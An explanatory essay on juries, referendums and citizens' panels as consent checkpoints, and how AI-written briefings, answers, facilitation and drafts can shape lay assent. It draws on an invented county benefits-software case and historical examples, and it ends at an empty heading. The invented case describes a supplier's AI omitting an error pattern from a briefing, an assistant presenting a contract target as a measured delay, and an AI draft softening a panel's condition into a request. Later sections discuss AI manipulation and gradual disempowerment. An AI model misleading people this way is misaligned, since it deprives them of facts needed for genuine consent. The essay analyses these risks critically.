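# Juries, referendums and citizens' panels as consent checkpoints when AI shapes deliberation

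## What a consent checkpoint is and where AI enters it

A consent checkpoint is a rule that a decision cannot take effect until a body of ordinary people has agreed to it. The best-known example is the criminal trial in common-law countries, where the state must convince a jury before it can imprison someone for a serious crime, unless the accused pleads guilty. A town also has a consent checkpoint if it must hold a public vote before its council can borrow above a set sum. Assent is the body's formal yes, which may be a verdict, an indictment, a vote or a recommendation. The sponsor is the party that wants the assent, such as a prosecutor, a council or a company.

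The people who give assent are rarely specialists, and they learn most of what they know about the matter from material that others give them. Lawyers, officials, campaigners and hired facilitators used to produce all of it. AI systems can now write the material, answer questions about it and draft the conclusions, and in some cases the sponsor chooses or owns the system. It then becomes hard to say whose judgement the assent expresses.

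Requiring the consent of ordinary people serves three purposes. It can improve the judgement, because they know things that officials do not and their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. It protects people, because a body with a veto can stop a government or company from acting alone. It also authorises the decision, which gives those who must live with the result a reason to accept it. AI can help with one purpose and harm another. For example, a clear briefing from the sponsor's own AI system might leave a panel better informed on most points but less able to refuse on the most important one.

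### The four main forms

| Form | Who convenes it | Who informs it | What a no does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | A court | Lawyers for both sides; the judge explains the law | An acquittal ends the case | Binds |
| Grand jury (chiefly US) | A court | The prosecutor, usually alone | Blocks the charges, though the prosecutor may be able to try again | Binds for the time being |
| Binding referendum | A government or legislature, sometimes after a citizens' petition | Rival campaigns, the press, sometimes an official pamphlet | The measure does not take effect | Binds |
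| Sortition panel | Usually a government or public agency | The organisers' briefing, experts, interest groups | Usually nothing automatic | Usually advises |

A trial jury hears a defence lawyer challenge the evidence of the sponsor, in this case the prosecution. A grand jury, which decides whether a prosecutor may bring charges, hears the prosecutor with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. In the US federal system it has 16 to 23 members, at least 12 of whom must vote to indict. A refusal to indict is called a no-bill. Of the four forms, the grand jury gives the sponsor the most control over the information, so it is the closest precedent for a panel that reads a briefing by the sponsor's AI.

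In a referendum, much depends on whether a yes vote permits or restricts the project. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. A yes vote limited development or set conditions on it in 28 of them and allowed or supported it in the other 13, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally. The sponsor has to win voters over only when the project needs a yes vote. When a yes vote would impose a ban, the sponsor can proceed unless the measure passes.

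A sortition panel is a group of citizens chosen by lot, usually balanced to resemble the population, who study a question and decide or advise on it. Citizens' assembly, citizens' jury and reference panel are other names for much the same thing. Panels have forty to eight hundred members, who often spend forty hours or more on the work, according to Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023). Governments usually set the question, and many hire a specialist organisation to run the meetings.

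Most of these panels only advise. Ireland's government, for example, must respond in parliament to the reports of its Citizens' Assembly, but it may reject the recommendations. An advisory panel is a consent checkpoint only if a further rule requires its approval before a decision can take effect. Sometimes the rule instead requires approval from a second body, such as voters in a referendum, and that vote is the checkpoint. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system, and the province put the proposal to a referendum the next year. It won 57.69 percent of the vote, short of the 60 percent the government had required, so the old system stayed.

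### Six points of entry: an invented case

Suppose a county wants to buy software to decide claims for housing benefit. The software would pay simple claims at once and suspend payment on any that look wrong until an official had reviewed the file. By law, the county cannot switch the system on until a panel of 48 residents, drawn by lot, approves it by majority vote. The officials who convene the panel are short of time and do not understand the software well, so they accept the supplier's offer to provide the briefing material: the texts, summaries and answers that members will use to decide. The supplier has its own AI model write this material. Both the supplier and the county's benefits office are sponsors here, and the supplier earns nothing from the contract if the panel refuses.

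AI can enter at six points: the wording of the question, the briefing material, the answers to members' questions, the facilitation, the drafting of the conclusions, and members' private use of chatbots.

AI can first enter a consent checkpoint through the wording of the question. A county clerk might ask a chatbot for a draft and get, "Should the county modernise benefit decisions so that families receive their payments sooner?" An equally accurate question would be, "May software stop a family's payment before an official has read the claim?" The two describe the same system but invite different answers. Sponsors and officials were shaping questions this way long before AI. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the council approved bonds of up to $50 billion and up to $5 billion for a data center, and residents collected 425 signatures against each ordinance to force a vote, which the city set for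 December 1, 2026. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, pointed out that the ballot covered only the bond financing and did not directly ask whether the center should go ahead. AI makes it easier to try many wordings. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects automated drafting to make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent, which would also put more machine-written questions in front of voters.

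The briefing comes next. According to the supplier's text, the software decides 97 percent of claims correctly. The county handles 40,000 claims a year, so the other 3 percent comes to 1,200 wrong decisions, a number the briefing does not give. Suppose also that the supplier's tests showed most of the errors fall on people whose working hours change from week to week, and that the AI left this finding out of the summary. This is a common-source error, a mistake or slant that reaches all deliberators at once because they rely on the same material. A mixed group of 48 people is normally good at catching mistakes because one member notices what another misses. Here they have all read the same page, so adding members would help only if one of them brought outside knowledge.

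The county's website offers panel members an assistant, built on the supplier's model and loaded with the briefing, to answer their questions. One member asks how long a wrongly suspended family would wait for its money, and the assistant replies, "Five working days." That figure is a target in the contract, and nobody has measured the actual delay. A human expert would have had to give the same answer aloud to 48 people, one of whom might have worked in a benefits office and been able to challenge it, but the assistant gives it privately to one member. Other members ask different questions, and unless someone keeps and reads the logs, nobody knows what the panel as a whole has learned.

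The panel meets at eight tables of six, and the county cannot pay for eight trained facilitators. Ovadya named the cost and training of facilitators as one of the biggest obstacles to such meetings, and already in 2023 saw significant investment in AI substitutes. At each table, a moderating program invites people to speak, keeps time and sums up. At one table, a woman who has lived through a suspended claim describes it at length and not very clearly. The program thanks her, lists "delays" as a topic covered, and moves on to data security. A tired human facilitator might do the same, but eight human facilitators probably would not all do it at once.

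Then someone has to write down what the panel decided. Thirty of the 48 members would approve the system only if an official reads each claim before payment stops. The AI's draft records that the panel "supports the system and asks the county to take particular care with vulnerable claimants". It is late on the last day, the sentence sounds reasonable, and the members pass it. The draft has turned their condition into a request, which the county may ignore. This can happen without anyone rigging the model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore warns that AI synthesizers are not neutral, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The values in the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and the models tended to narrow the range of moral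 views.

The county has least control over the sixth point, members' use of chatbots on their own phones. It could quickly replace the briefing if it had the money, but it would struggle even to find out what members had asked a chatbot. A member who doubts the 97 percent figure checks it at home, and the chatbot finds the supplier's press release and confirms it. The member now believes that two sources support the figure, but both got it from the supplier. Another member's chatbot may argue openly for one side (overt persuasion) or slip slanted content into a conversation about something else (stealth persuasion). How much either shifts a person's opinion has to be tested by experiment.

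### Proposals to make AI wait for public agreement

The invented county has real counterparts, and some of them concern AI itself. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publicised its new Statement on Superintelligence. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full wording.

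The second condition leaves open who would give the buy-in, in which countries, on what question and by what majority. Signatories read it differently. One of them, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, restated it as "widespread public consent", which is stronger because people consent only if someone has asked them and they were free to refuse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the statement simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the public. The institute released the statement with a national US poll in which 64 percent of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's co-founders, said AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did". But if buy-in is measured by a poll, it is a weak safeguard,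 because respondents need not study anything first, no decision legally depends on the result, and a company with a persuasive AI could try to raise the number.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a much more exact mechanism. A council of 100 Americans, selected at random for two-year terms, would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Developers would have to train their models to one of the three or give up federal contracts. Candidate texts would come from AI companies, research organisations and any public submission with 100,000 signatures. Before choosing, members would have three months of briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably vet them.

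This is a consent checkpoint on government purchasing, and it has the same weakness as the county's panel. Industry would help write the briefing and submit some of the texts for approval. Frazier also does not describe a way for the council to reject the whole pool.

Other plans consult the public without giving it a veto. Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation in three tiers, starting with AI companies' own models putting questions to hundreds of millions of users and producing an interim draft within months. Online discussions with AI facilitators would then test the draft. Finally, citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, could ratify, amend or replace it. No court would enforce the result, but it would carry weight in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. AI development would not have to stop while the assemblies met, and by the time they did, AI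 would have asked the questions, written the first draft and moderated the debate on it. Landemore recognises this danger and wants the slower human stages partly because of it. In a later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that rival companies and governments will slow down only if they can trust that the others are doing so too. They think evaluators engaged by the companies cannot supply that trust, so they look to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI likewise asks for public participation, with citizen deliberation "at the heart of" international AI governance.

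A veto over each decision may also be too slow in some cases. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or choosing a response within hours. They could instead set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials kept to them. Members would then be agreeing to a class of future decisions that they cannot yet picture, so they would depend even more on whoever describes the possibilities.

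The consent checkpoints that already have legal force concern data centers. By McCauley's count, US voters had decided 47 data center measures in 2026 by November 13, and 46 of the results limited development. Most of these votes were not consent checkpoints. Montminy sorted 50 measures from the year, including some still to come, into 24 bans and moratoriums, 10 advisory questions, 9 votes on specific projects, and 7 rules on approval and zoning. The votes on specific projects come closest to the definition, and some of the approval rules create a checkpoint for projects that nobody has proposed yet. A Massachusetts initiative, which could reach the ballot in 2028, would require two-thirds voter approval before any local data center permit. In October, Niebla (2026) reported in *Imperial County explores ballot measure to shift data center approvals* that the California county was exploring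 a measure to move approval of large technology projects from politicians to voters.

Two Wisconsin cities have gone further. In Janesville, residents responded to a proposed $8 billion, 11-building data center campus on a former General Motors site with an initiative requiring voter approval for any project there above $450 million, according to Ballotpedia's summary. It passed in November 2026 (Schulz, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, 2026). Port Washington had approved a $458 million tax incremental district, which pays for development out of later growth in property tax. In April, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for any new district above $10 million, according to unofficial results in Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). Opponents sued to challenge the new rule, but a judge dismissed their suit in October (Schulz,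 *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*, 2026).

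## How earlier consent requirements lost or kept their force

The voter-approval rules in Janesville and Port Washington are less than a year old, so sponsors have had little time to look for ways around them. Assemblies, juries and plebiscites have a longer record, and in several of them ordinary people still had to be asked after they had lost the power to refuse.

### Venice's popular assembly

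According to the website History Walks Venice, the general assembly of Venice, the concio, elected the doges, or heads of the republic, in the city's earliest times. In 1172 an assassin killed Doge Vitale II Michiel after a disastrous naval expedition, and a small group of electors from the leading families chose his successor. From then on the assembly could only acclaim a choice others had made. The Great Council came to hold the power to choose, and the noble families later made it a closed, hereditary body.

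Venice elected Lorenzo Tiepolo doge in 1268 through a series of draws and nominations, according to a chronicle translated in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*. The Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot, and a second draw cut them to nine. Those nine named 40 men, whom a draw reduced to 12. The 12 named 25, a draw left nine, the nine named 45, and a draw left 11. Those 11 named the 41 electors who chose the doge, and at least 25 of the electors had to agree. In the later rounds, an eleven-year-old boy drew the wax balls from a hat.

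The people of Venice gathered in St Mark's twice during a doge's election. Before the lots were drawn, an official explained the rules and the doge's oath, and the people approved them. Afterwards they heard who had won. The lots protected the noble families from one another's scheming, but the people were offered only one candidate. An official customarily introduced the new doge by saying, "This is your doge, if it please you". There seems to have been no settled rule for what would happen if the people refused. When Francesco Foscari became doge in 1423, officials dropped the words "if it please you", and the republic abolished the assembly.

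By then the assembly had been losing its purpose for 250 years. It kept its formal role of giving consent throughout, but it met after the real decision had been made, was given only one option and had no procedure for refusing. The invented county's panel would be in much the same position if the law required the county to consult it but did not say that the software must stay off if the panel votes no.

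### What grand juries hear

A US grand jury has the power that the Venetian assembly lacked. A federal prosecutor cannot normally bring a felony case to trial without an indictment, unless the accused waives the right to one. Its weakness is how grand jurors learn about the case. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025), by a former federal prosecutor and a former public defender, gives several reasons why modern grand juries indict almost everyone. The jurors need to find only probable cause, far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required at trial. They may rely on hearsay. The hearing is secret, and nobody cross-examines the witnesses on behalf of the accused.

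The prosecutor also decides what to leave out. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court held that judges may not throw out an otherwise valid indictment because the prosecutor withheld substantial evidence favouring the accused. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to disclose such evidence, but the accused cannot enforce the policy in court. In the county case, the supplier's AI similarly left the error pattern out of its summary.

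Federal grand juries, an early consent checkpoint, almost never refuse a proposed indictment. They returned 23 no-bills (refusals to indict) in 2007, when federal authorities began 68,413 criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). That is about one in 3,000, and 2007 had the most no-bills of any year in the last decade for which the Bureau of Justice Statistics published the numbers. For 2010, Zelinsky and Reiser give 11 refusals out of 162,000, or about one in 15,000. Neither rate is exact, because the two totals probably count different things (one case can have several defendants) and some of the 2007 cases would not have needed a grand jury.

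A low refusal rate also has an innocent explanation, which is that prosecutors drop many weak cases before a grand jury sees them, and the rest easily meet a low standard of proof. Zelinsky and Reiser suggest that grand jurors used to agree to indict partly because they trusted federal prosecutors to be fair. But when grand jurors nearly always agree, an outsider can't tell whether they do so out of well-placed trust or habit, so an indictment is very weak evidence of the strength of a particular case.

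### Plea bargaining

A trial jury hears both sides, but few defendants now reach one. In the 2022 fiscal year, about 90 percent of defendants in US federal criminal cases pleaded guilty and about 8 percent had their cases dismissed. A little over 2 percent went to trial, and some of those trials had no jury.

Prosecutors found that they could avoid jury trials without any legislature taking away the jury's powers. They could offer defendants a lighter charge or sentence for giving up the trial and threaten a heavier one for insisting on it. In the 1970s a Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years in prison for forging a check for $88.30. The prosecutor said that if Hayes refused to plead guilty, he would seek a new indictment under the state's habitual offender law, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, a grand jury approved the new charge, and a trial jury convicted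 him. He received the life sentence. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four.

Defenders of plea bargaining point out that juries still influence, to some extent, the cases they never see. Both sides consider what a jury would probably do, so a weak case should get the accused a better offer. But the prosecutor largely controls the gap between the sentence offered and the one threatened at trial, and if that gap is wide enough, even an innocent person may sensibly take the offer. A jury also acts for the public, which has an interest in seeing the state prove its case but no say in whether a defendant waives the trial.

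Anyone drafting a new consent checkpoint has to decide who may waive it. If a town required a public vote on every data center unless the owners of neighbouring land agreed to the project, a developer could avoid the vote by paying those owners to agree.

### The Courts and Tribunals Bill

In England and Wales, the government set out to send fewer cases to juries. The argument for doing so is that victims, and defendants who may be innocent, wait years for a trial. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, where juries sit, and almost a third had been waiting for a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

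The Courts and Tribunals Bill, introduced in February 2026, originally sent a middle band of cases to a judge sitting alone. These were some of the "either-way" offences, which either the Crown Court or a magistrates' court can try. The minister told MPs in April that judge-only trials save time (Hansard, 2026). A former Lord Chief Justice expected the saving to be "enormous", and the attorney general of Ontario said Canadian experience supported this.

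The Commons Justice Committee was less sure, and concluded that the government should have published firmer evidence of the time savings alongside the bill, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. It also warned that the bill could deepen mistrust of the courts among Black people, who choose jury trial more often. In 2022, 26 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants opted for the Crown Court, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* (2026). David Lammy, who proposed the cuts as deputy prime minister, had concluded in a 2017 review that juries were one of the few parts of the system where minority defendants did not fare disproportionately badly. Writing in PoliticsHome, Lord Anderson accepted that delays needed decisive action, with some trials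 listed as far ahead as 2030, but he saw no consensus that any time saved would justify the possible harm to the quality of justice and to public confidence.

Many MPs in the governing Labour Party were also uneasy. The Law Gazette reported that the bill passed its second reading by 304 votes to 203, but 88 Labour MPs had no vote recorded. On October 4 a new justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the general plan for judge-only trials, citing "the strength of feeling" against it.

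Much of the rest survived. The legal reform charity JUSTICE, which strongly opposes any restriction of jury trial, lists the main effects. Defendants in either-way cases would lose the right to choose the Crown Court, and judges alone would try long and technical fraud cases. Ministers could also raise the longest sentence a magistrates' court may impose from 12 months to 18 or 24 by secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises far more lightly than a new act. A higher limit would allow more cases to stay in the magistrates' court. According to the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page, the bill left the Commons on October 13 and reached its report stage in the House of Lords on December 1, so it was not yet law in early December.

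Lay people would still decide many of the cases taken away from juries, because most magistrates are unpaid volunteers. But the state appoints magistrates and they sit for years, while jurors are chosen by lot and serve only a short time. There may also be too few magistrates. The government wants 21,000 by 2029, up from about 15,000 in 2025, a target the Justice Committee called unrealistic. The ministry replied that it was on course, having appointed 655 between April and June 2026, compared with 384 in the same months of 2025.

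Two details of the bill matter for other consent checkpoints. A court would decide whether to have a jury, whereas previously the defendant, whom the jury protects, could insist on one. The fraud cases would also no longer go to juries because they are long and technical, as are most decisions about AI systems. The refusal rate would not show these changes, since the remaining juries could acquit as often as before.

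### Plebiscites

Some governments have held votes that could not change anything. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France in November 1799, brought a new constitution into force the next month, and only then asked French men to approve it. They voted by signing their names in open registers for yes or no. The government announced about 3 million yes votes and 1,562 noes. Historians who later checked the registers found only about half that many yes votes. The interior minister, Napoleon's brother Lucien, had inflated the local totals and added a block of votes for the army, most of which had never voted.

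The constitution would still have won by a huge margin if the votes had been counted honestly, but the fraud hid how few people had taken part. When voters must sign their names in front of officials, the only safe way to say no is to stay at home, so turnout was the only figure that might have embarrassed the government.

Nazi Germany also annexed Austria first and held the vote afterward. German troops crossed the border on March 12, 1938, a law declared the two countries united on March 13, and the referendum followed on April 10. The regime barred Jews from voting and printed ballots with a large circle for yes and a small one for no. It announced that 99.7 percent had voted yes.

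Voters in both countries were asked to authorise something that had already happened, so rejecting it would have meant undoing it. A sponsor can create a mild version of this situation without fraud or intimidation. If the county had switched on its benefits software as a "pilot" six months before the panel met, members who opposed it would have had to vote to remove a working system after staff had moved to other jobs and money had been spent.

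### Why some grand juries refused in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors still controlled what grand jurors heard in 2025, as they had in 2007, but grand jurors began refusing to indict. Zelinsky and Reiser counted at least six failed attempts to obtain felony indictments in Washington, D.C., by early September. One grand jury refused to indict Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at federal officers. Others refused to indict two people accused of threatening President Trump. Prosecutors in Los Angeles also failed to obtain indictments in some cases from immigration protests.

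Grand juries continued to refuse indictments in 2026. One in Washington declined to indict Democratic lawmakers over a video urging service members to reject illegal orders. On October 27 another refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against Trump in 2022, as Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026) reported in *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*. Three days later grand jurors refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*.

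When grand juries refused to indict, prosecutors sometimes tried again. They took the case of Sydney Reid, a protester accused of assaulting a federal officer, to three grand juries in about a month, and all three refused. In December 2025, two grand juries in Virginia, a week apart, declined to revive a mortgage fraud case against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, after a judge had dismissed an earlier indictment. A senior Justice Department official, Aakash Singh, reportedly told prosecutors to "simply impanel new grand juries" when sitting ones refused. Department rules allow a second attempt only with the approval of the local US attorney, who heads the office seeking the indictment. Zelinsky and Reiser argue that trying again until a grand jury agrees violates the Fifth Amendment, although the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to resubmit cases in a 1920 ruling.

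Prosecutors also got around the grand jury by charging Reid and Dunn with misdemeanours, which need no indictment. Trial juries then acquitted both.

Nobody knows how common refusals have become. Federal rules require a grand jury's foreperson to report a refusal to a judge only if charges are already pending, so other refusals may leave no public trace. The news of the Hutchinson case came from two people who spoke anonymously. Some courts have begun to track failed indictments, and the Stanford law professor Robert Weisberg told Bloomberg Law that notices of them would let Congress question a US attorney with many refusals. In September 2026 the watchdog group CREW asked the committee that advises on federal criminal rules to consider requiring notice whenever a grand jury refuses to indict. So far the evidence consists mostly of prominent cases that leaked, and it leaves out the politically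 charged cases in which grand jurors quietly approved the charges.

Zelinsky and Reiser think the 2025 cases were weak and should never have been federal felonies. Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because a magistrate judge examined the complaint in Reid's case and found probable cause, the same standard grand jurors apply. The jurors probably also asked whether a scuffle in which an agent's hand was cut deserved a felony charge carrying up to eight years in prison. Ordinary people tend to ask that question even though an official briefing on probable cause doesn't include it.

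The prosecutor controlled the evidence presented in the room, but the grand jurors also knew things from outside it. The White House had published footage of Dunn's arrest, edited like a film trailer, and Hutchinson's testimony had been national news. Jurors in Washington could see the federal deployment on their own streets and had heard the president's supporters and critics argue about it for months. Zelinsky and Reiser add that jurors no longer trusted the department to be fair once the administration openly set out to prosecute its enemies. They compare the refusals to indict with those of colonial grand juries, which would not indict the printer John Peter Zenger in 1734 or the leaders of the Stamp Act protests in 1765.

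The jurors may simply have disliked the president. About nine in ten Washington voters voted for his opponent in 2024, and Los Angeles and the Virginia cities where the James case failed also lean Democratic. The known cases are not enough to distinguish partisanship from a fair judgement that the government was abusing its power, and both may have influenced some jurors.

Grand jurors who want to refuse can do so easily because they vote in secret with the prosecutor out of the room, give no reasons, and face no penalty for their answer. These rules were the same in 2007, so they cannot explain why refusals rose. Since then, jurors had learned more from other sources and come to trust the sponsor less. The county's panel could have the same voting rules and still lack that outside knowledge and distrust, because hardly anyone has an opinion about benefits software before reading the briefing,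 and few people have a reason to distrust the company that wrote it.

### Do institutions heed people because they need them?

All these cases come from states that depended heavily on their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions responsive, and that AI could end it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence a state both deliberately, for example by voting, and without trying, because the state depends on their work, taxes, military service and everyday compliance. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Officials, police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed much of the security apparatus, a government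 would lose those reasons to respond to its citizens. Elections could continue, but they would have less influence on the government. Kulveit and colleagues see the nearest existing example in the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can ignore citizens it does not tax.

Plea bargaining fits this account best. Prosecutors once needed a jury for most convictions. Plea bargains gave them an easier substitute, and trials became rare though no one repealed the right to one. The English bill is similar, since its supporters mainly argue that judges and magistrates can do the same work faster. AI did not supply the substitute in either case, but a capable AI system would make substitutes easier to provide in many more areas. AI could also help preserve juries. The Ministry of Justice plans to use it to help schedule cases, and if courts became efficient enough to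 clear the backlog, the main argument for restricting juries would disappear.

Venice fits less well, because the republic abolished its popular assembly in 1423 while it still relied on free men to row its galleys. The nobles needed the people's labour and general acquiescence, but they could have both without their approval of a particular doge. Napoleon needed conscripts and taxes on an enormous scale, which may be why he wanted to show 3 million yes votes, but that need did not make him count them honestly. A ruler who depends on the public has a reason to make it look as if the public has consented, and a staged vote can do that about as well as a real one.

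The Justice Department needed the votes of the few dozen residents on the grand juries of 2025 and 2026 because the Constitution requires an indictment and judges will not try a felony without one. That need was narrow, since the department did not depend on the residents economically. Such a legal requirement can protect a consent checkpoint even when the state could easily do without the people on it, as long as someone enforces the requirement against the sponsor.

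Kulveit and colleagues answer that the government also needs the judges, clerks and marshals who enforce the rule. If it could replace them with AI systems it controls, the requirement would depend on the government's willingness to obey it. Historical cases cannot settle whether this would happen because, as the paper acknowledges, no state has ever been able to function without its people. Rentier states support the argument only partly. Norway has lived well on oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. If that is right, a consent requirement is more likely to survive when it is well established before the state stops needing the people it protects.

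A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. People can resist during that time, sometimes successfully. The British government dropped its general plan for judge-only trials because MPs, lawyers and campaigners objected while they still had the votes and the standing to be heard. They were defending a right that most people already knew they had, and a new panel on AI would start without that advantage.

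## Deciding what makes lay assent count

A new panel on AI would also start without an agreed test of whether its assent counts. Lay deliberators relied on the words of lawyers, campaigners and officials long before AI, so the fact that people read AI-written material is not enough reason by itself to reject their assent, though that would be the simplest test. The philosopher McKenna points out in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that people have much of their knowledge only because they depend on others for it. The briefing on the benefits software would have misled the panel just as badly if a county official had written it with the same 97 percent and the same missing finding.

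Some writers want to limit AI's role for other reasons. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that using language models in high-stakes decisions can undermine the legitimacy of the process, and often prefers a simpler algorithm that does roughly the same job. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adopts Lazar and Manuali's view that language models should be kept away from formal democratic procedures and used to improve public discussion outside them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that chatbots are not proper partners in argument, in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on their own norms.

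These objections identify a real loss, because panel members can ask an official why she left out a finding and hold her to the answer, but a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the text. The county could make up for much of this loss by making a named person answer for the briefing. None of the objections shows that a particular panel's consent was worthless because AI wrote its briefing.

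### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is a better reason to reject assent. Most medical ethicists think it invalidates a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), though they disagree about which influences count as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common distinction between rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

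Philosophers have three main accounts of manipulation, and each fits some cases but misses others. One defines it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, but a child nagging for a phone hides nothing. Another defines it as trickery that produces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention, which nagging does not obviously do either. A third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which fits nagging well but does little to explain a cleverly misleading chart. Someone designing a consent checkpoint can follow the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, in practice, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is really a problem.

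A briefing can manipulate people even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the supplier sincerely believes in its software but leaves out the errors affecting people with irregular hours, because it fears the panel would make too much of them. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls it rational manipulation when a persuader who believes a conclusion deliberately withholds a true fact because the listener might count it against that conclusion. This fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it works only while the listener does not know about it.

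The listener's expectations matter too. Courts tell jurors that some kinds of evidence, such as past misconduct, may be kept from them, and people expect a salesperson to dwell on a product's strengths. Breakey does not consider it rational manipulation to withhold evidence in such settings. The supplier's text would therefore be less objectionable in a brochure under the supplier's name than in an official county briefing, although a panel that read only the brochure would still not learn the omitted fact.

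It is harder to say whether AI can manipulate people without intending to. The supplier might have its model write fifty versions of the briefing, try them on volunteers and keep the one that wins the most approval. That version might omit the error pattern even though nobody decided to hide it. Some philosophers say manipulation requires intent, so this case would not count. Others would count it if the designers took too little care over how their system influences people. The answer matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for judging the panel's assent, because the members lack the same fact either way.

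### Four conditions

A usable standard can therefore look at what the members knew and were free to do, without first settling what manipulation is. Their assent counts if four conditions hold:

1. Members can refuse without penalty.
2. Members can challenge the material.
3. The errors and omissions in the material are not material, meaning that correcting them would not give a reasonable member a new reason to change sides.
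4. The decision would probably survive an equally accurate briefing by a rival author.

The first condition rules out Napoleon's open registers, where voters had to sign a no in front of officials. It also rules out the Venetian acclamation, because refusal must have an effect. The hard cases are those in which a sponsor predicts that refusal will have bad consequences. For example, a supplier's warning that the county will keep paying claims slowly without the software is relevant if true. But threatening to cancel an unrelated donation to local schools would punish the panel for refusing.

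To challenge the material, members need to ask for the evidence behind a claim, hear from someone who disputes it, and get the answer before they vote. A defence lawyer does much of this for a trial jury, but nobody does it for a grand jury. The county's question-answering assistant can't stand in for someone who disputes the claim, because it draws on the same briefing the members want to test. If a member asks it whether the 97 percent figure is right, it can only repeat the figure.

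The third condition allows small mistakes, since a rule against all errors would void nearly every verdict and referendum. A wrong date for the software's launch would probably not matter. The omitted error pattern does matter, because a member could reasonably accept mistakes that fall at random but reject mistakes that fall mostly on shift workers. Limited space excuses some omissions, and Breakey accepts that persuaders must choose which points to put first. But Breakey notes that this excuse weakens as the document gets longer, and that burying a fact in the fine print to suppress it is still suppression. AI can produce a 300-page briefing at almost no cost, so the county should also ask whether members could realistically have found the fact.

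Two briefings can both meet the third condition and still lead to different votes. One might open with the 38,800 claims a year that the software decides correctly and a family paid within a day, and the other with the 1,200 it gets wrong and a family left waiting. Each gives the other's figures further down. If the panel would approve the software after reading the first briefing but reject it after reading the second, its approval depends largely on who wrote the briefing. The fourth condition says "probably" because the same members can't start over without remembering the first briefing, though parallel panels can help estimate how they would have voted.

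An author who finds a strong argument that the rival missed might seem to fail this condition unfairly. Giving the rival the same argument and comparing again fixes this, because any remaining difference comes from wording, order and emphasis.

Close votes are a more serious difficulty. A referendum won with 50.3 percent would often have gone the other way if the official pamphlet had been worded slightly differently, whoever wrote it. There may still be good reason to make the result legally binding, because disputes have to end. But sponsors should treat it as only weak evidence that the public consented to that particular measure.

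The conditions apply only to a body that has met and said yes. They would not have helped Paul Hayes, whose prosecutor penalised him for insisting on a trial but did not interfere with the jurors' votes. They also do not stop a sponsor from avoiding the checkpoint.

### Comparing AI with human authors

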